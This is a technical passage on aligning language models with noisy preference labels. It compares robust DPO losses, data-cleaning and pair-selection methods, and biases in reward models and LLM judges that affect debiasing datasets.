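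Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with 5, 10, 20 or 30% of labels randomly flipped, and compared each resulting model with one trained by DPO on the original labels. On the Vicuna prompts, PLC-DPO won 67, 66, 71 and 62% of comparisons at those flip rates, and ROPO won 56, 55, 65 and 57%. The other four methods each won less than 40% at the highest flip rate. With Qwen2.5-7B and 30% flips, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO was smaller, at three points on Nectar and one on ORPO-mix.

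### Why a method can beat DPO trained on unflipped labels

Luo and colleagues tested PLC-DPO, RW-DPO and the noise-correcting form of rDPO in the same experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two passes over 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds, and compared every model with DPO trained on unflipped labels. They also measured each model's accuracy, the share of held-out pairs with unflipped labels that it ranked as labelled. All results are percentages.

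| Flip rate | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, rDPO (true rate) | Win rate, PLC-DPO | Win rate, RW-DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | 53.8 | 52.8 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 65.3 | 61.2 |

With 30% of labels flipped, both new methods beat DPO trained with none flipped. One possible reason is that the original labels already contained errors. In a test by Cho and colleagues, a separate reward model disagreed with 23% of UltraFeedback labels, and Wu and colleagues attributed Dr. DPO's lead on unaltered data to label errors too. Such errors could account for the new methods' lead of three or four points when no labels were flipped, but they can't explain why performance held steady when 30% were.

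The methods also failed to find most of the added flips. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each method's total correction fell on flipped pairs. At flip rates of 10, 20 and 30%, PLC-DPO's share was 10, 20 and 30%, exactly what chance would give. RW-DPO's share was higher, at 26, 43 and 51%, but it discounted only about 30% of the flips and left the rest at full weight. It also discounted 11 to 13% of the other labels. It reversed no labels, since at the settings Luo and colleagues used, a weight can't fall below 0.54, which comes close to ignoring the pair.

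More likely, both methods change the model faster. Discounting pairs that the model disagrees with lets the other margins grow, as it does with absolute error. Plain DPO improved a lot with more training in this set-up. On unflipped labels, its win rate rose from 38% after one pass to 50% after two, while RW-DPO reached 49% after one. The reward model that judged the responses may give higher scores because of this faster change.

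The accuracy figures support this reading. RW-DPO ranked pairs less accurately than DPO at every flip rate, and its accuracy fell by four points as its win rate rose. At 30% flips, cDPO had the highest accuracy (66.9%) and the lowest win rate (29.9%). Because a higher general win rate can accompany worse ranking, a developer who wants a model to prefer fair answers to stereotyped ones should measure that preference directly.

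### When a model grades its own labels

The main objection to these methods is that they can preserve or reinforce the model's own mistakes. In the earlier example, a model favors long answers, so it scores the stereotyped answer higher in debiasing pairs whose fair answer is shorter. Training with absolute error can give those pairs too little weight to correct the model. A method that reverses labels would train the model to prefer the stereotyped answer, making it more likely to repeat the mistake on similar pairs.

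PLC-DPO guards against this by keeping the reference model fixed, starting with plain DPO, and keeping corrections small until one share clearly dominates. In a test by Cho and colleagues, the first fifth of training accounted for only 2% of the total correction. Extending the DPO start from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed how well the method identified flips, and raised its average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%.

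Cho and colleagues also tested whether the flipped shares were higher for pairs with wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the average flipped share was 0.47 on those pairs and 0.20 on the rest. Unflipped pairs still received over 60% of the total flipped share because there were so many more of them. A random flipped pair had a higher share than a random unflipped one 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the flips fell on hard pairs instead, this figure dropped to 49%, and with only 5% of labels flipped it was 29%.

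This is more favorable than the chance-level result that Luo and colleagues found for the same method. Luo and colleagues calculated the corrections from the finished model, which had been trained on every flipped pair twice and may have learned some of the wrong labels by then. Cho and colleagues instead added up the shares during training.

In another check, the flipped shares predicted where a separate reward model would disagree with UltraFeedback's original labels, scoring 78% on the same scale. But that reward model was also the main judge of the win rates. The result shows that the trained model and the judge have similar preferences, possibly including the same biases.

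Weights can also come from a different signal. Qu and colleagues check whether preferences hold when the prompt is reworded, and their network sets each pair's weight from the gains of its two responses. On Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely separated correct pairs from flipped ones. The weights are always positive, so they never reverse a label.

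Qu and colleagues also trained the network on a small set of clean labels instead of using rewording. The win rate was higher in two of six settings and up to nine points lower in the other four. They suggest that the clean set may not have represented the full data well. Clean labels still have an advantage for debiasing, because they can contradict a stereotype that the model reproduces under every wording.

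All these tests used random or artificially placed flips, which don't teach the model a consistent wrong rule. Luo and colleagues describe how flips that depend on the features of the responses can teach one. If a minority of labels is wrong in this way, the initial DPO fit can point in the wrong direction, and RW-DPO then stays close to it. Their guarantee that the method finds clear flips holds only if the initial fit already points in the right direction.

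Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how many labels a method kept, discounted and reversed. In a debiasing project, a developer can count these separately for each group and topic, then have people read a sample of the reversed pairs. If the reversals cluster on pairs whose chosen answer goes against a stereotype, the model is probably reversing the labels meant to reduce its bias.

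## Removing or relabelling pairs before training

Developers can also clean the data before training. A detector marks pairs whose label or content looks wrong. The developer then removes the marked pairs or flips them by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. People can inspect the resulting fixed dataset and use it with any loss.

### How detectors mark suspect pairs

The simplest detector is an LLM judge that scores both responses and marks the pair if the rejected one scores higher. Yeh and Li used GPT-4o as the judge in PrefCleanBench, their benchmark comparing 13 cleaning methods, and asked it to consider harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, among other qualities. A judge with these instructions may mark pairs whose chosen response is fair but short.

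Reward models can also identify pairs that may be mislabelled, in two ways. The first uses models trained on the dataset itself to calculate the reward gap, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Yeh and Li averaged the gaps from eight such models and marked the 10 to 40% of pairs with the smallest gaps. However, these models also learn from the wrong labels. The second method takes a vote among public reward models trained elsewhere. Yeh and Li used six, and marked a pair if more than half of them scored the rejected response higher, or all of them in a stricter version. For the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, the LLM judge costs about $350, and the vote takes less than six hours on four H200 graphics processors.

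Other rules use the prompts and ignore the labels. In one, a model tags each prompt with its topics and tasks, and the developer keeps either the 6,000 prompts with the most tags or the 6,000 that cover the most varied tags. Another rule uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It divides a response's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. A ratio above 1 means the prompt doesn't help predict the response, so the two may not belong together.

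PerpCorrect, which Kong and colleagues published in 2024, uses perplexity to find flipped labels. For each pair it computes

$$D = \log \text{ppl}(\text{chosen}) - \log \text{ppl}(\text{rejected}).$$

A positive $D$ means that the model finds the chosen response less likely, token for token. Before preference training this reveals nothing, because $D$ is spread around zero for correct and flipped pairs alike. Kong and colleagues therefore train a copy of the model with DPO on about 50 pairs with trusted labels. After that, correct pairs cluster around some value $-a$ and flipped pairs around $+a$. PerpCorrect fits two bell curves with the same standard deviation $s$ to the data, which also gives an estimate of the flip rate $\epsilon$. The two curves, weighted by $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, cross at

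$$D^* = \frac{s^2}{2a}\,\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

Pairs above this cut-off are more likely to be labelled wrongly than correctly. To separate the curves further, the method retrains the copy on the pairs it classifies with the most confidence, after flipping the labels of those with very high $D$, and repeats this several times. It then flips the label of every pair above the cut-off. The overlap of the two curves estimates the share of labels that will still be wrong. If 20% of labels were wrong to begin with, 11% will still be wrong when the curves' centres are two standard deviations apart, and less than 2% when they are four apart.

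### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

For PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets of 8,677 to 160,800 training pairs. They first trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO, one pass each. A separate "gold" reward model scored the finished model's answers. The table gives the average scores:

| Detector | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
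|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| LLM judge | remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| LLM judge | flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap | remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap | flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote | remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
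| Majority vote | flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompt complexity | keep 6,000 | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompt variety | keep 6,000 | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Perplexity ratio, chosen response | remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Perplexity ratio, difference | remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Perplexity ratio, difference | flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Only removal by majority vote raised the score on all four datasets. Of the 52 cleaned datasets, 30 produced a worse model than the original data. Removal beat flipping in 16 of the 20 cases where the same detector could be used for both. On HH-RLHF, though, flipping by majority vote raised the score to 7.01. That fits the *RLTHF* experiment, in which reversing a quarter of the same dataset's labels improved DPO.

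On PKU-SafeRLHF, which consists of harmful requests, flipping the pairs marked by majority vote cut the score to 3.18. Flipping can't fully explain the drop, because removing the pairs marked by unanimous vote halved the score, to 3.27. Yet removing the pairs marked by majority vote, which include all of those and more, raised it by a third. Two other reward models also gave their lowest scores to the three runs that ended near 3.2. The models trained in those runs may have switched from refusing harmful requests to complying, which small changes in the data might trigger.

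### Why removal usually beats flipping

Flipping a label is right only if the rejected response is better. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs marked by the majority vote and 50 unmarked ones. Many marked pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without product data. The responses were generic or invented, so neither order of the pair taught anything useful. Some marked labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

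*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in an earlier study of HH-RLHF. Annotators judged pairs again, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as options. Only 2% of the disagreements among them came from plain labelling mistakes. Most came from different standards, different criteria or subjective questions. When annotators agreed that both responses were bad, the most common reason was harmful advice. In one pair, a user asks whether to rob a neighbour late at night, and both responses help with the plan. The 2% figure probably understates plain mistakes in the whole dataset, because careful annotators should agree on those errors.

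Even when every pair has a better response, flipping needs a more accurate detector. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a detector marks 200 pairs. By the earlier rule for random flips, $n$ pairs at flip rate $\epsilon$ are worth about $n(1-2\epsilon)^2$ clean ones. The three options are then worth:

| Wrong labels among the 200 marked | No cleaning | Removing | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
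| 100 | 360 | 450 | 360 |
| 120 | 360 | 512 | 462 |
| 160 | 360 | 648 | 706 |

Flipping becomes the better choice when about 70% of the marked labels are wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved at every stage of data collection when pairs that had failed checks by both people and language models were added back with their labels flipped. A marked label is more likely to be wrong when it has failed two separate checks.

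Debiasing pairs made by hiding the image often need to be removed rather than relabelled. When the response written without the image happens to be correct, the two responses are equally good, and flipping the label would teach the model to prefer guessing.

### How far the benchmark results carry

The gains from majority-vote removal on UltraFeedback (0.14) and HelpSteer2 (0.33) may be due to chance. On HelpSteer2, removing 10% of pairs by reward gap gave a score of 5.66, while removing 20% gave 6.53, so results can vary a lot for no obvious reason. The gains on HH-RLHF (1.29) and PKU-SafeRLHF (2.16) are larger. Yeh and Li also tried four other base models, and removal raised the score with all four on both of these datasets, but with only two on UltraFeedback and one on HelpSteer2. When they kept the original model and tried seven other loss functions on the four datasets, removal raised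 the score in 26 of 28 cases.

Yeh and Li say that removing 20 to 30% of pairs works best, but their average scores don't show a clear optimum. For the two detectors they tested with different shares, removing only 10% gave the highest score in four of eight cases. The main table uses whichever share gave the best results, which gives these two detectors an advantage. The majority vote had no such advantage, because the vote determines how many pairs to remove.

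The second measure in PrefCleanBench is hard to interpret. GPT-4o compared answers to 200 test prompts per dataset, and ties counted in favour of the model trained on cleaned data, which would therefore score above 50% even against an equally good model. On UltraFeedback, every cleaning method scored at least 58%, although ten of the 13 lowered the average reward. With 200 prompts, chance can also shift a result by about seven points.

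The gold reward model is itself learned and may share preferences with the six voting models. Two other reward models also favoured majority-vote removal over no cleaning in seven of eight comparisons, but they could share those preferences too. None of these scores measures social bias.

Part of the benefit may come from shorter training rather than better labels. The two prompt rules ignore labels and keep less than 4% of HH-RLHF, yet both raised the score on that dataset. They also cut training from about 2,500 DPO steps to fewer than 100, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Training on random subsets of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from shorter training, but the benchmark doesn't include them. Cleaning also changes the imitation stage before DPO, where flipping a label trains the model to write the response that was originally rejected.

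### Filtering compared with robust losses

PrefCleanBench also allows a direct comparison with rDPO, the loss that corrects for a known rate of random flips:

| Training | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original data | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO, after majority-vote removal | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| rDPO, original data | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
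| rDPO, after majority-vote removal | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

On the original data, rDPO scored below DPO on all four datasets. Cleaning improved rDPO's scores on all four, but they stayed below those of DPO without cleaning. The low scores may be due more to the training settings than to the loss. Yeh and Li list one set of training settings for all losses and give no flip rate for rDPO. Since rDPO has a larger gradient on every pair, a learning rate that suits DPO may be too high for it. Keeping the same flip rate after cleaning would also overcorrect.

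In 2024, Kong and colleagues compared PerpCorrect with robust losses on data with known random flips. The table shows how well the model phi-2 matched the preferences in the test set, in percent. OASST1 is a collection of conversations from the OpenAssistant project.

| Method | HH_Golden, 10% flips | HH_Golden, 40% | OASST1, 10% flips | OASST1, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 93.2 | 55.0 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
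| cDPO | 97.2 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 49.2 |
| rDPO | 96.5 | 84.6 | 64.0 | 45.2 |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 98.2 | 96.4 | 71.3 | 68.5 |

PerpCorrect did best in every column. rDPO came close on HH_Golden at the lower flip rate, but did worse than plain DPO on OASST1. The test suits PerpCorrect because every added error is a reversed label, which flipping corrects. PerpCorrect also trains on the trusted pairs, whereas cDPO and rDPO use them only to set the flip rate. With Llama-2-7B and 40% of HH_Golden labels flipped, PerpCorrect scored 95% with 50 trusted pairs but only 81% with ten, below rDPO's 90%. PerpCorrect is also slow, because it repeatedly trains a copy of the model and recomputes $D$ for the whole dataset.

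With Llama-2-7B on the same dataset, combining the two approaches by following PerpCorrect with rDPO instead of DPO helped slightly when 40% of labels were flipped and hurt slightly at lower rates. PerpCorrect worked best with IPO, which then scored about 98% at every flip rate. Without PerpCorrect, IPO's score fell from 98% with 10% of labels flipped to 62% with 40% flipped.

ROPO, which alternates filtering with a robust loss, can do worse than DPO on data that don't need treatment for noise. In tests by Cho and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B, ROPO won 26% of comparisons with DPO on the Nectar dataset as published, but 69% after they flipped 30% of the labels. On ORPO-mix, the corresponding figures were 50% and 69%.

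### Selecting pairs for other reasons

Newer methods try to find the pairs that help a particular model, whether or not their labels are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence by checking whether training on it moves the weights in the same direction as training on a separate validation set. They split the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. The middle third worked best. The low-influence third made the model worse at ranking test pairs, and the high-influence third led to overfitting.

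Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours even with a 1-billion-parameter model. The practical method, LossDiff-IRM, therefore uses two scores that take five minutes to compute, the margin and how much the loss on the pair falls when the model trains on the validation set. It keeps pairs in the middle range of both. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the 64% of UltraFeedback that it selected won 87% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the model before DPO. Filtering with a reward model gave 84%, GPT-4 scores 81%, random selection 76% and the full data 78%.

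The chosen pairs differed between models, especially between model families, so a dataset cleaned for one model may not suit another. Selection also depends on what the validation set contains. If that set has no debiasing pairs, the method may discard them from the training data.

Other work uses labels for separate qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found that these labels conflict on nearly 30% of UltraFeedback pairs. In their method, each pair needs a label for only one quality. They train a small reward model for each quality, with a correction for length, and use the other models to check the label. For a pair labelled on quality $k$, the preference divergence is

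$$\text{PD} = -\sum_{j \ne k} \Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the chosen response's lead on quality $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If a response chosen for honesty leads by 0.5 and 0.8 on two other qualities and trails by 0.2 on a third, its divergence is −1.1. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative values, on which the qualities agree.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on the selected 30% of UltraFeedback gave a length-adjusted win rate of 26% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 21% for all the data and 20% for a random 30%. When the researchers raised the share of conflicting labels from 10% to 30%, the win rate for all the data fell to 16%, while the selected pairs still gave 25%. Training on the pairs with the most conflict made the model worse than it had been before preference training.

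For debiasing, however, some conflicts between labels are useful. If the stereotyped response is more detailed, a fairness label will conflict with a helpfulness label. The method would tend to drop that pair, even though it shows the model which quality should take priority.

Some methods select pairs based on what they cover together. *DOG-DPO* (2026) chooses safety pairs that differ in what they teach, and reports results competitive with training on the full data while using 11.6% of the pairs. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) weighs what a pair teaches against what it makes the model forget. Any such method should have to beat a random subset of the same size. The title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) makes that point about active selection in online DPO, where the model generates new responses during training.

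### What filtering can throw away

A filter can improve average label quality and still remove many of the pairs that matter for debiasing. Suppose these pairs make up 2% of a dataset, and a filter removes 30% of all pairs but 70% of the debiasing ones. Their share of the remaining data falls below 1%. This can happen if the model used to detect wrong labels scores long answers higher or has the same bias as the raters.

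Pairs on rare topics are at risk of being wrongly removed or relabelled because a reward model may not have learned to judge them. These topics also often matter more to some groups than to others. Yeh, Wang and colleagues cite a survey of chatbot users in which women and nonbinary people discussed LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. A filter that judges this topic badly would therefore remove more of their contributions than of men's. A rule that favours complex prompts could also drop short questions that test a stereotype.

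Voting can remove minority views, a danger that Yeh and Li acknowledge for automated cleaning in general. If one group of raters objects to a phrase that most people accept, reward models trained on majority preferences will mark those raters' labels as mistakes. Any filter that removes pairs with low margins or high losses can also remove hard pairs with correct labels. Selective DPO, a 2025 method, removes such pairs deliberately, keeping only the pairs with the lowest validation loss.

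Developers can limit these losses by applying the filter separately to each topic and group and having people read the debiasing pairs it marks. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that select pairs the model is uncertain about, where a new label provides the most information. Sending such pairs to careful raters costs more than deleting them, but it keeps the topic in the data.

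### When to filter, change the loss or do both

The choice depends mainly on what an audit finds when people read a sample of the data:

| What the audit finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Few wrong labels | Use plain DPO, since filtering and robust losses can both make results worse |
| Poor prompts, or two bad responses | Remove the pairs, because no loss can learn a good answer from them |
| Labels reversed by a fault or a known careless rater | Flip them, if a second check confirms that most are wrong |
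| Scattered errors that detectors can't find | Keep the pairs and use a robust loss |
| Both poor pairs and scattered errors | Remove the poor pairs, audit again, then use a robust loss |
| Errors concentrated on one group or topic | Have people relabel those pairs |

If the robust loss needs a flip rate, it should be the rate that remains after cleaning, not the one from the first audit.

Under IPO's squared loss, a pair has more influence the further its margin is from the target. A pair at a margin of −2 has five times as much influence as one at zero, which fits IPO's steep decline in the tests by Kong and colleagues. Some common advice therefore needs care. For data with 15% wrong labels, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests rDPO if the rate is known and IPO if it isn't, on the grounds that wrong labels have limited influence under IPO. Absolute error does limit their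 influence, and it doesn't require knowing the rate.

The same guide suggests dropping pairs on which fewer than 70% of raters agree. With three raters per pair, a two-to-one majority is only 67%, so the rule would keep only unanimous pairs. That would remove many of the contested questions about groups of people that a debiasing dataset needs.

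## Rater errors that follow the bias being removed

A rater who holds a stereotype will err most often on the pairs meant to remove it, so debiasing data are prone to errors concentrated on one group or topic. When an audit finds such errors, a robust loss or a filter can make them worse.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one clearly better response. On 900 ordinary pairs, 10% of the labels are wrong. The other 100 pairs concern a stereotype, and 60% of their labels wrongly favor the stereotyped answer. The dataset then has 90 + 60 = 150 wrong labels, an overall flip rate of 15%, which is low by the standards of published datasets.

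On the stereotype pairs, only 40% of the labels favor the fair answer, so DPO learns to prefer it with a probability of 0.40. rDPO, set to a flip rate of 15%, corrects this figure as if the errors were random and aims at

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.15}{1 - 0.30} = \frac{0.25}{0.70} \approx 0.36.$$

The correction enlarges whatever majority the labels show, and here the majority favors the worse response. The table gives the probability that each loss trains the model to assign to the better response, if data are plentiful and the model learns the two kinds of pair separately.

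| Loss | Ordinary pairs | Stereotype pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| cDPO, set to 15% | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| rDPO, set to 15% | no limit | 0.36 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, $q = 0.5$ | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0 |

Absolute error is a symmetric loss, but its guarantee holds only when every pair's flip rate is below one half, so here it fully learns the majority's wrong preference. cDPO comes closest to the right answer only because it weakens all preferences. A model that treated all pairs alike would fit the 85% of labels that are correct, so the damage depends on how much of what the model learns from ordinary pairs carries over to the pairs that raters tend to mislabel.

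A filter can make the labels on stereotype pairs less accurate without anyone noticing, because the overall flip rate still falls. Suppose an LLM judge errs on 10% of the ordinary pairs and 60% of the stereotype pairs, independently of the rater, and the developer removes every pair on which the two disagree. Only nine of the 738 ordinary pairs that remain have wrong labels. On the stereotype pairs, the filter removes 24 wrong labels and 24 correct ones, leaving 36 wrong and 16 correct. The overall flip rate falls from 15% to 6%, while the rate on stereotype pairs rises from 60% to 69%. If the judge errs on exactly the same pairs as the rater, the filter removes nothing.

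All this depends on raters being wrong more often than right about the stereotype.

### Reward models that prefer stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models and examined five in detail, all with high scores on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models. One of their tests uses StereoSet, in which a short context comes with a stereotyped continuation and an anti-stereotyped one that fits equally well. Converted from log-odds, their results show how often the models scored the stereotype higher:

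| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Skywork-8B | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% | 52–67% |
| Occupation | 827 | 58% | 48–61% |
| Race | 976 | 43% | 33–50% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% | 33–46% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% | 41–55% |

Skywork-8B looks neutral overall only because its biases on gender and occupation cancel those on race and religion. The gender result also holds beyond these five. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred the reverse.

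Neither continuation is more correct, so a neutral model would choose the stereotype half the time. If a debiasing dataset counts the anti-stereotyped sentence as better, a neutral rater would mislabel half of the pairs, and some of these models would mislabel two-thirds of the gender pairs. The 60% in the example is therefore realistic for single sentences. The figures depend on the prompt's wording. InternLM2-7B, one of the five models, chose the stereotype in 41% of all pairs, but this rose to 55% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation.

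The models made fewer mistakes when comparing a safe response with an unsafe one. Even on these pairs, four of the five did worst on discrimination, where they misranked 14 to 24% of pairs, compared with 4 to 10% on information hazards.

A model with a high benchmark score can still have the gender leaning. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52) more, but not stereotypes about gender (−0.37, which could be chance). Choosing the model that avoids stereotypes most is also risky. InternLM2-7B ranked an irrelevant sentence above a stereotyped one that fitted the context in 56% of pairs, compared with 5 to 13% for the other four models, so using it as a rater might teach a model to change the subject. The earlier study *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that most reward models had no overall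 preference between stereotypes and anti-stereotypes, but UltraRM preferred the stereotype for every demographic group.

Reward models for image generation have similar biases. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of matched images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown, then for each prompt fitted a regression of the score on race, gender and their combination. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps, an average of 27 named an occupation. These gaps tended to follow US employment statistics, with images of each gender scoring higher for the jobs that gender mostly does. However, images of men also scored higher for many majority-female jobs, while images of women did not score higher for majority-male jobs. Two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked White people highest even for prompts such as "dishonest",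 so they were not simply associating White people with good qualities.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured the effect of optimizing images for these scores. They started with images of people of a known race and gender, paired with a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", and adjusted the generator's random input to raise the score. Of the people who were not originally White, a classifier labelled 89% as White after optimization with HPS and 76% after optimization with ImageReward. The classifier relies on CLIP, an image-text model that has its own biases. But far fewer people changed race when the researchers lowered the score instead, which suggests that the reward models caused the change.

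Some of these errors come from human raters. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found a strong imbalance in favor of White people in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, two datasets of human choices between images. The reward models trained on those choices, including versions of HPS, amplified the imbalance.

### Position, length and group in LLM judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, showing each pair in both orders. A judge without position bias would choose the first response half the time. The deviation from one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen favored one position 69% of the time. Yet Qwen was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs again in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992.

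Length had almost no effect in the same tests, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and English text, and warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared. An average near zero is also weak evidence about pairs in which a long, stereotyped answer is compared with a short, fair one.

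A vision-language judge's average accuracy can hide a large bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) splits a benchmark by whether people had preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation or detail. GPT-4o agreed with people on 66% of all pairs, but its accuracy was 59 points lower when people had preferred the less informative answer. Such pairs make up 32% of the benchmark, so GPT-4o must have been right on about 26% of them and 85% of the others. Removing the image lowered its overall accuracy by one point. Equalizing the length of the answers reduced the gap to 45 points, so length explains only part of it.

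This is the subgroup example in real data, with a higher error rate. In data for reducing language bias, the rejected response is often a confident guess that ignores the image, and a judge of this type would tend to prefer it. The same models often answered correctly when asked the question directly. Zou and colleagues therefore have the judge correct both responses against the image and then compare them with the corrected version, which improved judging performance by up to 9.8%.

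LLM judges also agree with some groups of people more than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that the labels of all base models and most instruction-tuned ones were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones, while gender gaps stayed below 0.01.

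Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, gave 12 LLMs only biased material and counted how often they called it unbiased. On the rejected responses of BiasDPO, a preference dataset for reducing social bias, the models missed between 0.5% (Qwen2.5-3B) and 31% (Llama-3.1-8B) of cases. A model that called everything biased would miss nothing, so the lowest rates may not reflect good judgment. In a separate set of questions, models missed more bias when the question was not negative, such as who was giving someone the chance to learn to use a phone. Debiasing pairs about flattering stereotypes may therefore be mislabeled more often than pairs about insulting ones.

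### Auditing error rates by group

Random-flip methods need one flip rate for the whole dataset, while an audit by group needs a topic tag on each pair and enough careful labels for every tag. In the example, a random sample of 200 pairs would include about 20 stereotype pairs. If 12 of those had wrong labels, the 95% interval for their flip rate would be 39–81%. In a larger dataset with the same rates, sampling 200 stereotype pairs would narrow the interval to 53–67%, enough to show that most stereotype labels are wrong.

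The split that Zou and colleagues used works for any suspected cue, so the tags need not be demographic. It compares the rater's error rate on pairs where the cue points to the better response with the rate on pairs where it points to the worse one. For length, the two groups are pairs whose fair answer is longer and pairs whose fair answer is shorter.

With separate error rates of 10% and 60%, rDPO's target probability would be 1 on both kinds of pair. But labels that are wrong 60% of the time contain very little information. By the earlier rule for random flips, 100 of them are worth $100(1-1.2)^2 = 4$ clean ones. If careful people relabel the same 100 pairs and get 10% wrong, the new labels are worth 64 clean ones.

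The checkers must not share the raters' bias, so an LLM judge is unsuitable unless people have already checked its verdicts on the same topic.

### Swapping the group named in a pair

A swap test doesn't require anyone to know the right label. The developer changes the group throughout a pair, in the prompt and both responses, and has the rater judge it again. If the rater prefers the letter about skill when the applicant is Mark, and the letter about warmth when the applicant is Maria, the label depends on gender. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states the general condition for a judge that gives scores:

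$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)],$$

where $s$ is the score and $T$ is any change that leaves the content and logic of the answer as they were. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a variant that leaves the responses alone and attaches a note about the author, such as "male" or "uneducated".

Some labels will change by chance. A rater who makes random errors on 10% of pairs and judges each pair twice will give different labels 18% of the time, so only changes beyond that rate indicate a leaning. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) instead measures bias only on pairs that the judge got right at first.

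*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) checked its judge for gender bias by replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and having the judge evaluate the texts again. The pattern of findings across 19 categories hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.991 and 0.987. However, a rank correlation would not detect a shift of the same size in every category.

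The test can't detect a preference that a rater applies to every group alike. A rater who prefers warm letters for everyone passes, as does one who always prefers the longer answer, even if the longer answers in the data are the stereotyped ones. The test also requires pairs in which the group doesn't change the right answer, which rules out, for example, some medical questions. Changing only the group is harder in images than in text. The matched images that Abdel Magid and colleagues used sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background.

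### Mixed panels of raters

Adding raters helps only if their leanings differ. If three raters each mislabel 60% of the stereotype pairs independently, their majority is wrong on 65%. Replacing two of them with raters who err on 30% lowers that to 34%. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that the biases of LLM judges cancel out with enough data. It proposes jointly estimating the judges' preferences for position, length and their own writing, then correcting for them.

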